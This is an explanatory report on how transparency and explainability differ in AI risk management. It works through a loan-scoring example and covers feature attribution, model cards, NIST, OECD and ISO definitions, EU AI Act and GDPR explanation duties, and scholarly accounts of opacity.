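# Transparency and explainability in AI risk management: how they differ, why they are confused, and what opacity costs

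## What transparency, explainability and risk management mean

Laws, standards and company policies call for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent and explainable. Transparency is the extent to which relevant information about a system (its data, design, tests, limits and use) is available to a given party. Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a true and understandable account of how the system produced its outputs. Opacity is the lack of either or both. Transparency and explainability matter for risk management, which is the organised work of finding out what could go wrong with a system, judging how serious it would be and acting on the result.

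"Transparency" and "explainability" are often used together, sometimes as synonyms, and official bodies define them differently. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) write in *Transparency as Answerability* that such terms have partly overlapping meanings in law, policy and engineering, which causes considerable confusion about what AI systems must provide and to whom. A lending example helps to distinguish transparency from explainability.

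### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank gives every loan applicant a score:

score = 500 + 2 × income in thousands + 5 × years at current address − 40 × missed payments

The bank refuses anyone who scores below 580. On average, applicants earn 50,000, have lived at one address for six years and have missed 0.5 payments, which gives a score of 500 + 100 + 30 − 20 = 610. One applicant earns 45,000, moved two years ago and has missed two payments. This applicant scores 500 + 90 + 10 − 80 = 520, so the bank refuses the loan.

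This applicant scores 90 points below the average applicant, and an explanation can start from that gap. Earning 5,000 less than average lowers the score by 10 points, four fewer years at the address lower it by 20, and one and a half more missed payments lower it by 60. Together, these account for the whole gap. Engineers call an input a "feature", and a split like this one is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for an output.

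Lenders in the United States do something similar when they tell applicants why they were refused. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of all applicants, which is the calculation above. Another is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose those people on average earn 45,000, have six years at their address and have one missed payment, which gives them a score of exactly 580. The refused applicant is 60 points short of them: 20 for the address, 40 for the missed payments and none for income. Both splits are correct, but the first explains the distance from a typical applicant and the second explains the distance from someone who got the loan.

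*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) generalised this arithmetic. In a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, each input's share is its weight times its distance from the average, provided that the inputs vary independently of one another. Income's share, for example, is 2 × (45 − 50) = −10. When inputs interact, their shares depend on the order in which they are changed. Suppose the bank deducts a further 30 points from anyone who has both less than three years at an address and more than one missed payment, so that the applicant now scores 490. Starting from the average applicant, if the address is changed first, it lowers the score by 20 points and the missed payments lower it by 90. If the missed payments are changed first, they lower it by 60 and the address lowers it by 50. Lundberg and Lee's solution, which comes from game theory,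 is to average over all the possible orders. The address then accounts for 35 points of the new 120-point gap, the missed payments for 75 and income still for 10.

They proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only this one meets three conditions: the shares sum exactly to the output, an absent input gets no share, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the result holds only once someone has chosen a "value function", the rule that sets what counts as the model's output when only some of the inputs are known, and that choice has its own consequences. The two baselines for the refused applicant are a small example of the same problem.

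### What the attribution leaves out

The applicant now knows that the missed payments lowered the score the most, but not whose repayment records were used to set the weight of −40, how often the score is wrong, or whether the missed payments happened at all. The records may come from another country or from ten years ago. The formula also doesn't show why the bank chose 580 as the pass mark. If both missed payments are false entries, the applicant's correct score is 600 and the bank should have lent the money, but if only one is false, the correct score is 560 and the refusal stands. The split into −10, −20 and −60 is accurate arithmetic in all these situations, so the applicant can't use it to tell them apart.

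The applicant here lacks information, and whether they can get it is a matter of transparency. Brännström and colleagues studied an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to use. They argue that the question of why a candidate was rejected concerns a whole process of criteria, competition and decisions, of which the algorithm is one part. They therefore treat transparency as a relation between a system and a person in a given role, such as candidate, recruiter or auditor. The system is transparent to that person to the degree that it can answer the questions someone in that role can legitimately ask.

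Some information about a system can't be disclosed because nobody has it. The bank can count the approved borrowers who defaulted, but it never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. It therefore can't tell how often the score wrongly rejects people, unless it lends to some applicants below the pass mark to find out.

Some explanations give people less detail than the full split. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender must disclose the principal reasons, which must be factors it actually scored, but it need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can simply list "length of residence". Our applicant could receive a lawful notice listing missed payments, length of residence and income, with no numbers, and might not guess that missed payments mattered six times as much as income.

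### One property without the other

The bank might instead rent the formula from a vendor that keeps it secret. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's *Article 3*, would then call the vendor the provider and the bank the deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds and runs its own score would be both.

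The secret formula is explainable but not transparent. It is easy to follow, and the vendor's staff can account for every point of every score, though neither the bank nor the applicant can see it. If the vendor let the bank score made-up applicants, the bank could recover the entire formula with four tests. An applicant with zeros in every field scores 500, and raising each input by one in turn reveals the three weights. These tests would not reveal the records the vendor used to set the weights, or the vendor's own results on how often the score errs.

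The reverse case is a large neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of simple calculations with millions or billions of weights between them. If its developer publishes all the weights, the training data and the test results, outsiders can check where the data came from, rerun the tests and compare error rates for young and old applicants. The system is then highly transparent, but someone who asks why a particular applicant scored 520 may get no account that is both true and short enough to understand. Each input mixes with all the others on its way through the layers, so no single weight stands for missed payments. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of large language models, describes transparency as disclosed parameters together with features that users can observe, and a system could fully meet that description even if nobody could explain any of its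 outputs.

If the bank published its three-weight formula along with the data and the tests, the score would be both transparent and explainable. The German credit bureau SCHUFA has gone some way in this direction. Its new score runs from 100 to 999, and consumers can add up their points from its twelve criteria themselves. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reported in March that it was to replace the older basic score. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks, chiefly because people can see the criteria and recalculate the result. On the definitions above, that is mostly explainability. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, describes complaints to advice centres from people whose rating dropped under the new score although their finances and payment habits had not changed. One of them called the drop neither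 transparent nor justified. That person can add up the points but cannot learn from the total why SCHUFA now awards points differently.

A system is neither transparent nor explainable if, for example, the vendor keeps its neural network secret and the bank receives only a score, such as 520, for each application it submits. When the bank refuses an applicant, the only reason it can give is that the score was too low.

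Neither transparency nor explainability makes a score accurate or fair. A bank could publish and fully explain a formula that took 40 points from everyone born abroad, and the formula would still be unfair. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, makes this point about transparency, but adds that transparency is still useful because people struggle to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair.

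In this report, interpretability means how far people can directly understand a model's internal workings. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a formula that prices a property by its floor area, number of rooms and postcode. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) treats the formula as highly interpretable because a reader can follow the calculation. But the term has no settled meaning. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) includes a diagram of how the computer scientist Zachary Lipton relates interpretability, transparency and explainability. According to a correction added beneath it after publication, Lipton instead treats interpretability as the overarching concept, with transparency and post hoc explanations as its two branches.

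A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has given its output. The EDPS guidance gives the example of a neural network that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. LIME alters the image in many small ways, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to the results, which it uses to map the regions that influenced the prediction. The same kind of probing exposed the vendor's loan formula, but there a few tests recover the model itself, whereas on the network they yield a simpler model that resembles it near one input. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, while a complex one needs a separate "explanation model" to approximate it. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it reflects what determined the output, and attributions that lack it can mislead.

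### Model cards and system cards

Feature attributions explain one decision at a time. Developers most commonly describe a model as a whole in a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* as a one- or two-page record to accompany any trained model that a developer releases. They suggested sections on who built the model and when, its intended and unsuitable uses, performance measures, test data, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. Above all, they called for test results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex, because an average can hide poor performance for some people.

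A card for the loan score might state that the developer built the score for personal loans, that nobody has tested it on mortgages, and that it wrongly refuses applicants under 25 more often than applicants over 40. A refused applicant could use the card to judge how much to trust the score, but would not learn from it about the 60 points for missed payments. Mitchell and colleagues noted that developers may not be able in practice to provide details of the training data, and that the card should not require a company to reveal proprietary techniques.

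A system card does the same job for a whole system. Few products consist of one model. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 studies of their use. It lists safety filters, third-party software and user interfaces among the other parts of a system, and notes that components can behave differently when combined. The bank's system includes the feed that supplies data on missed payments, the pass mark, and the clerk, who may or may not be able to overrule the result.

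Winecoff and Bogen also distinguish documentation from transparency. A company can keep complete records that never reach the people who need them, and what it publishes may leave out the most important details. Even when published, a technical report of more than 50 dense pages is useful to few people other than researchers.

### The five steps of risk management

The usual scheme for managing risk comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), a standard that applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. An organisation identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates whether they are acceptable, treats those that are not, and monitors the outcome. Banks and insurers have their own practice, model risk management, in which they document, validate and monitor the models they rely on.

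The loan score creates risks for both the bank and the applicant. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a bank that follows the standard may think first of loans that go bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and an applicant refused by mistake has suffered harm even if the bank loses no money.

**Identification.** At this step, the bank lists what could go wrong. It needs to know what the vendor designed the score for, which borrowers' records were used to set the weights, and where the figures for missed payments come from. In its guidance, the EDPS tells EU institutions to ask providers for this kind of information before they buy, and warns that many will give vague or limited answers about their data. The bank also needs a general explanation of which inputs count and whether they raise or lower the score.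 From this, it would notice that each year at an address adds five points. Someone with average income and an average payment record who has just moved house scores exactly 580, the lowest passing score. If young people or recent immigrants move more often than others, years at an address partly stand in for age or origin. The EDPS similarly warns that postcodes can act as a proxy for household income.

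**Analysis.** The bank now estimates how likely each risk is and how bad the result would be. In the simple scheme that the EDPS describes, the risk is the product of the two. One risk is that a missed payment on file is false. The formula shows that one such entry lowers the score by 40 points, as much as 20,000 of income or eight years at an address would raise it. That is enough to take the average applicant from 610 to a refusal at 570, and anyone whose correct score lies between 580 and 620 would lose the loan. The bank learns this from the explanation, but to estimate the probability it also needs to know how often the records are wrong and how many applicants fall in that band. If one file in a hundred has a false entry, and 30 applicants in a hundred fall in the band, then about three applicants in every thousand are wrongly refused (assuming that errors are no more common in the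 band than elsewhere). The bank therefore needs the formula to know which applicants are exposed, and the error rate to estimate how many of them are harmed.

**Evaluation.** Whether three in a thousand is acceptable depends on criteria that the bank has to set for itself, which is why the EDPS leaves both this step and the analysis to each organisation. The bank needs the results of the analysis, preferably by group, since three in a thousand overall could be one in a thousand for most people and twenty in a thousand for others. It also needs the explanation, because it must decide whether it is willing to defend its reasons. Under the CFPB commentary, a lender has to disclose a factor that was a principal reason for a refusal, even if its connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. If the bank would be embarrassed to write "length of residence" in a refusal letter,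 its score relies on a reason that it is not comfortable defending.

For **treatment**, the explanation shows where the bank could intervene. A false entry takes 40 points off a score, so a single error could have pushed someone below the pass mark only if their recorded score is from 540 up to 580. The bank could have a clerk check the payment records of everyone in that range. Our applicant, at 520, would fall outside it, so the bank would have to extend the check down to 500 to catch people with two false entries. Alternatively, the bank could drop the address from the formula. That would lower the average applicant's score by 30 points, to 580, so the bank would also have to move the pass mark or reset all the weights. For any of this, it needs to know whether the contract lets it alter the vendor's score, whether the source of the payment records will confirm an entry, and how the altered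 score performs in new tests. ISO cautions that controls may not always have the intended effect.

**Monitoring.** Conditions change after the bank has fitted its score. The EDPS gives the example of a credit model trained on loans from a stable economy and then used in a crisis, when inflation and unemployment are very different. The loan formula would go wrong with no obvious sign. If wages and prices both rise by a tenth, the average income goes from 50,000 to 55,000 and the average score from 610 to 620, although nobody is any better able to repay. Comparing attributions between years would show that the extra ten points come from income alone. To see whether the change matters, the bank needs a record of who has repaid since, notice from the vendor whenever it alters the weights, and a way for applicants to report errors in their files.

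## How standards and laws define the two requirements

The bank will find different accounts of the transparency and explainability it owes people, depending on which official text it consults. NIST treats the two as separate properties, EU legislators made explainability part of transparency, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, put both under one heading.

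### Separate, nested or joined

NIST lists "accountable and transparent" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "explainable and interpretable" as another. It says that transparency can answer what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the result means to the user. In the loan example, the "what" is that the system returned a score of 520 and the bank refused the loan. The "how" is that the score lost 10, 20 and 60 points. The "why" might be that borrowers with missed payments have defaulted more often, and that the bank considers anyone below 580 too risky. NIST therefore uses "interpretability" for the meaning of an output, whereas engineers more often use it for the inner workings of a model.

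The three questions fit NIST's longer definitions only loosely. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. This information includes design decisions, training data, the model's structure and who decided to deploy it, which is much more than "what happened". Under the same heading, NIST recommends tracing a system's decisions back to parts of its training data, which seems closer to explaining an output than disclosing a fact. NIST is revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

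The EU AI Act's list of definitions includes neither transparency nor explainability. Recital 27 comes closest to defining them. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which create no duties of their own. This one repeats principles that an expert group drew up for the European Commission in 2019. It treats explainability as one part of transparency, which means developing and using AI in a way that allows "appropriate traceability and explainability", letting people know when they are dealing with AI, informing deployers of a system's capabilities and limits, and informing affected people of their rights.

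The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2024) contains a principle called "transparency and explainability". Under it, organisations should give people a general understanding of AI systems, make them aware when they are interacting with one, and provide information that lets people harmed by an output challenge it. Where feasible and useful, they should also give plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output. This last requirement describes explainability, but the principle uses that word only in its heading, and the OECD does not say where transparency ends and explainability begins.

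The same system can satisfy one of these definitions and fall short of another. One example is the neural network whose developer publishes the weights, data and test results, but whose individual scores nobody can explain. Under NIST's scheme, it does well on transparency and badly on explainability. Under recital 27, it is at best partly transparent, because transparency there includes explainability. Under the OECD principle, both this network and the vendor's secret formula comply in part, so a buyer told only that a system "complies in part" would not know which requirement it fails to meet.

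International standards come closest to separating the two requirements cleanly. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published a separate document on each in 2025. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to making models and systems explainable and interpretable. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the vocabulary for this family of standards, defines a system as transparent if appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders, and as explainable if it can express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. It has a separate entry for the transparency of an organisation, which concerns whether the organisation communicates its activities and decisions, such as the bank's choice of 580 as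 the pass mark.

Financial authorities also use the terms differently. In its *Principles to Promote Fairness, Ethics, Accountability and Transparency* (2018), the Monetary Authority of Singapore treats explanations as part of transparency. It says firms should disclose that they use AI and, on request, explain what data they used about a customer and how the data affected the decision. Five US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, made explainability the main term in their 2021 request for information on AI in finance. They defined it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and distinguished between explaining a model's overall functioning and explaining a single outcome.

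| Text | Transparency | Explainability | Who should receive what | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, 2023 | Extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to people who interact with it | A representation of the mechanisms behind a system's operation | Operators, overseers and users: information suited to their role and knowledge | No |
| AI Act, recital 27 | Traceability and explainability, notice of AI use, information on limits and rights | No definition; part of transparency | Deployers: capabilities and limits. Affected people: notice and their rights | No, but it guides the reading of binding articles |
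| OECD principles, revised 2024 | No definition; shares a heading with explainability | No definition | Everyone involved: general understanding and notice. Affected people: data, factors and logic where feasible, and the means to challenge | No |
| ISO/IEC 22989, 2022 | Appropriate information about the system is available to relevant stakeholders | The system can express the important factors behind its results understandably | Depends on the stakeholder | No, unless a law or contract adopts it |
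| Singapore principles, 2018 | Disclosure of AI use, plus explanations on request | No definition; part of transparency | Customers: what data the firm used, how it counted, and the consequences | No |
| US agencies, 2021 | No definition | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | Nobody; the agencies were asking firms for comments | No |

### Risk lists that merge the terms

A bank may work from a ready-made list of AI risks instead of reading these definitions closely, and such lists often put the two problems in one entry. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas*, a public catalogue, has an entry called "lack of model transparency". IBM attributes this risk both to insufficient documentation of how a model was designed, built and evaluated and to a lack of insight into its inner workings. The atlas has a separate entry for output that nobody can explain, so a model with impenetrable workings belongs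 under both.

The *AI Risk Repository* (Slattery and colleagues, 2024), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled from dozens of earlier frameworks, has a category called "lack of transparency or interpretability". Its description deals almost entirely with the difficulty of understanding or explaining how AI systems reach decisions, and barely mentions missing documents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act this summer, also lists "a lack of transparency of the AI system" among the risks inherent to AI, alongside bias, unpredictable behaviour and weak security, but does not define the phrase.

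A merged entry in the bank's risk register, such as "lack of transparency: high", is a problem because it covers two risks with different remedies. For the secret formula, the remedy is to get documents from the vendor, or to write a contract that obliges the vendor to supply them. For the published network, there are no more documents to get. The bank would have to commission an analysis of the model, replace it with a simpler one, or accept that it can't explain individual decisions and limit what it uses the network for.

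Comparing the wording of these texts can show that the terms are ambiguous, but not that the ambiguity does any harm. The bank's risk staff, for example, may see at once which problem they have and ignore the label. Some divergence is also to be expected, because the texts have different purposes and NIST and the OECD were not trying to define terms for each other. Only evidence of how people in organisations behave can show whether they ask for the wrong thing as a result.

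### What the AI Act calls transparency

The binding articles of the AI Act use "transparency" for duties that have little in common. The duties differ in who must inform whom, and about what.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the results and use them properly (European Commission, *Article 13*). High-risk systems are either AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts (Annex I) or AI for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and border control (Annex III). Article 13's test of transparency is close to explainability because it depends on whether the deployer can make sense of a result.

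The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. When appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups and information about the training and test data. All of this is disclosure of the kind found in a model card. Two other items concern explanation: the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and any information that helps deployers interpret the output. But both apply only "where applicable", and the act does not say when that is. A provider whose model offers no explanations could argue that the first item isn't applicable.

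The recital behind Article 13, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, goes further than the article. It presents transparency as the response to the "opacity and complexity" of some systems, and calls for designs that let deployers understand how a system works. That requires more than interpreting its output. A clerk can learn that a score of 520 signals a high risk of default without knowing how the system produced it. The European Commission's short summary above the article blurs the distinction further by replacing "interpret" with "understand", although the Commission warns that its summaries have no legal force.

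Even a provider who supplies explanations may leave the deployer misinformed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a doctor, the deployer, who uses a model to predict heart disease. The provider supplies feature attributions and a plot that shows how the share assigned to age varies between patients. In one case, the plot rises with age, so the doctor would naturally conclude that the model would predict a higher risk for this patient if the patient were older. In fact, the predicted risk falls when age increases and the other inputs stay fixed, because the shares assigned to those inputs also change with age. The doctor has information relevant to explaining the output, as Article 13 provides, and still misinterprets the output. The paper proposes that each explanation come with an "explanation card" stating which conclusions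 the explanation supports.

Article 50, by contrast, is meant to let people know when they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. *AI Act*, a law firm's briefing (Kowalski, 2026), sets out its four duties. Providers must ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must tell people when a system is used to recognize their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. They must also label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. A chatbot that opens with "I am an AI system" can satisfy the duty about direct interaction even if no one can explain its answers and its developer has published nothing about it.

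The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) cover only Article 50, so they don't help a bank explain its credit scores. They appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties took effect. The European Commission (2026) approved their content but left formal adoption until every language version was ready. The guidelines aren't binding, though Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission means them to shape how national authorities enforce the article. Most of the guidance concerns scope. Kowalski reports that users must be told they are dealing with an AI system no later than the first interaction, in any clear format. The rule doesn't cover a customer service employee who uses AI assistance. A picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower doesn't count as a deepfake, because nobody would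 think it was real.

The act's documentation duties have different recipients. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation, including the system's general logic and main design choices, so that authorities can check compliance, but the article gives the deployer no right to read it. Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models on which other companies build products. Their providers must keep documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model's weights under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. Under this exemption, open weights replace documents that might have helped people use the model safely.

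### Which duties apply now

The duties also start at different times. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules through a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, lists the delay as 16 months for the Annex III uses and 12 months for the Annex I products.

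| Provision | Who informs whom | What they must provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | Provider informs authorities | Technical documentation | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 13 | Provider informs deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | Same as Article 11 |
| Article 50 | Provider or deployer informs people exposed to the system | Notice of AI, marks and labels on AI-made content | 2 August 2026 |
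| Article 53 | Provider of a general-purpose model informs authorities, other developers and the public | Model documentation and a summary of training content | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | Deployer informs the person affected | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on the face of the text |

Existing systems have extra time to comply. Generative systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output, a deadline that passed this week. General-purpose models released before August 2025 have until August 2027, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

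The exemption is much broader for high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 111, the act applies to a system already on the market before the high-risk rules take effect only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, one lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor who supplies a score to a single bank in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to others for years without writing the instructions that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. It is not obvious whether resetting a credit score's weights each year would be a significant design change and so end its exemption.

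### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only one of these provisions with "explanation" in its title, and legislators added it late in the drafting, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand an explanation from the deployer. The official text (European Commission, *Article 86*) requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

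This wording refers to a decision by an organisation in which the system plays some part, whereas the European Commission's summary of the article refers to decisions made by high-risk AI systems. The difference matters to the bank because, if it has to explain its own decision, it must account for the pass mark and what the clerk did as well as the score. It might not have to explain how the system weighed the inputs, unless that counts as a main element. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* uses credit scoring to argue that "explanation" should be read broadly because the technical methods for generating explanations are inadequate by themselves. It prefers that decisions be justified, an idea it calls "justifiable AI". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, says an explanation must enable people to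 challenge a decision effectively.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The European Union postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general starting date of 2 August 2026 should hold. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives that date, and *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, states that duties the amendment does not address keep their original dates. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes the Annex III uses high-risk is Article 6, in the postponed Section 1. On one reading, the list in Annex III is enough, and people have had the right since August. On the other, no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not yet apply to anything. Neither the amended Article 113 nor the recital that explains the delay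 settles this. Applicants face a further problem because Article 111 exempts existing systems from "this Regulation" as a whole, which, taken literally, includes Article 86.

The reading that the right already applies seems the better one to me on the text alone, but a court could go either way.

The delay may matter less than it appears, because Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that the article is secondary to an older right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

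Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets people subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the agency how it had reached that result, and the dispute over how much it had to reveal went through the Austrian authorities and courts.

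The Court held that the agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. It also rejected any general rule that trade secrecy defeats the request. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

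The ruling comes close to defining explainability in law, since it requires an account that is both true ("actually applied") and understandable. It also separates explanation from disclosure more sharply than the AI Act does, because a company can disclose everything and still fail to explain. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* cites the ruling only to show that the GDPR requires some form of explanation, but the ruling requires more than that.

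The GDPR right has a gap where a human makes the final decision. The Court narrowed this gap in an earlier case about SCHUFA in 2023, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 covers more of the remaining cases because it applies to decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, which can include decisions made by a person. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules took effect on 20 November 2026, also gives consumer borrowers a right to an explanation from the lender whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data.

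### The loan score under these duties

The secret formula may not legally be an AI system. The definition printed alongside artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the formula qualifies, because it infers very little when it adds up three weighted inputs, but the vendor did derive the weights from repayment records. This question doesn't arise under the GDPR, which covers automated decisions however simple the method.

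If the formula does count as AI, Article 13 would require the vendor to disclose much of what the bank could not learn from its four test applicants, including the score's accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance by group and details of the data. The article doesn't clearly require the vendor to hand over the weights. The bank could argue that it can't interpret a score of 520 without them. The vendor could reply with a table of default rates for each band of scores, which would show what 520 means but not how it was calculated. In NIST's terms, the table would provide interpretability and the weights would provide explainability. The word "interpret" in Article 13 could support either position.

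Article 50 does not help the refused applicant, because receiving a refusal letter from a bank is not interacting with an AI system. Under Article 86 or the credit directive, the applicant can ask the bank, which then has to explain the formula. The bank has never seen the formula, so it would need the vendor's help or permission to run the four tests. If the vendor calculates the scores itself, as Dun & Bradstreet did, the applicant may also be able to demand an explanation from the vendor under the GDPR. The vendor could give a useful explanation without revealing any of the weights. For example, it could say that the applicant would have passed with no missed payments on file and everything else the same. That would be true, since the score would be 600, and it would tell the applicant which entries to check.

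The published neural network would largely satisfy the authorities, because they can inspect the weights and rerun the tests, and the developer already has most of the material for the Article 11 documentation. Article 53 does not apply, because a model that only scores loans is not a general-purpose model. But Article 13 also requires information that is concise and comprehensible to deployers, and millions of weights are neither. If an applicant made a GDPR request, the weights would be the kind of answer that the Court rejected.

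The lender therefore needs a separate explanation of each refusal, and a post hoc approximation of the network may not describe the procedure the network applied. A counterfactual explanation, which states what would have changed the result, is easier to check because the lender can run the network again on the altered data. With the three-weight formula, the refused applicant would pass by earning either 30,000 or 40,000 more, but a network might approve the applicant at the first income and refuse at the second. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proves that a counterfactual gives no reliable information about a model's behaviour unless it holds over some range, either around the suggested change or around the applicant's present data. The paper's sample card for a loan applicant gives such a range by stating that the result holds as long as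 the applicant increases their savings by enough and does not open a checking account. The Court did not say whether a lender has to provide such a range.

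## Conceptual and mathematical arguments about opacity

A duty to disclose or explain helps only when disclosure or explanation can remove the opacity. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of machine learning to three sources: companies and governments keep systems secret, most people cannot read code, and the models work at a scale and complexity that even experts cannot follow.

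Disclosure removes secrecy, and it doesn't have to be public. The loan vendor could show its formula only to the bank's auditors. People who lack the skill to understand the disclosed material also need training, or an intermediary who can read it for them. Disclosure doesn't remove complexity either, so the neural network remains opaque even though its developer publishes everything.

A single system can have several of these sources of opacity at once. A bank might spend months negotiating for access to a vendor's secret network, then find that its staff lack the skills to read it. If the bank hires someone who can, that person might still find nothing in the weights that people would recognise as a reason.

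### What experts cannot see

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers only the opacity that skilled people face, not opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill. Even skilled people may lack any of three kinds of knowledge.

Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the rules it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Large climate models can lack it. Programmers build them from sub-models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and use "kludges", local fixes with no basis in theory, to make the parts work together. After enough of them, the program may no longer run the algorithm that the scientists would describe.

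Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, calculated the same function with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

Run transparency is knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their measurements, which nobody could discover by studying the algorithm or the code.

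Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. A published loan formula is functionally transparent, but a missed payment recorded in error is a fault in a single run. If the bank asked the vendor for "more transparency" after wrongly refusing a loan, it might get the formula again when it needed the log of the input data.

Sometimes an explanation method reveals information that disclosure left out. Google researchers used a trained image network to generate pictures of the features it used to recognize dumbbells, and the pictures included arms. They concluded that the training data might not have included any dumbbells without an arm holding them. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency because the explanation method uncovered a fact about the training data.

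In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford doubt that being able to see a system is enough to understand or govern it, and they list ten limits of transparency as an ideal. For instance, disclosure may reach people who have no power to act on it, or a company may bury the important facts under a mass of other material. A refused applicant who can see both the formula and the false entry in their file is no better off if the bank has no procedure for correcting files. The objection has less force for the bank's own risk staff, who can change the pass mark or cancel the contract. The argument leaves open how much disclosure achieves when the recipient has that kind of authority.

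### Transparency as answerable questions

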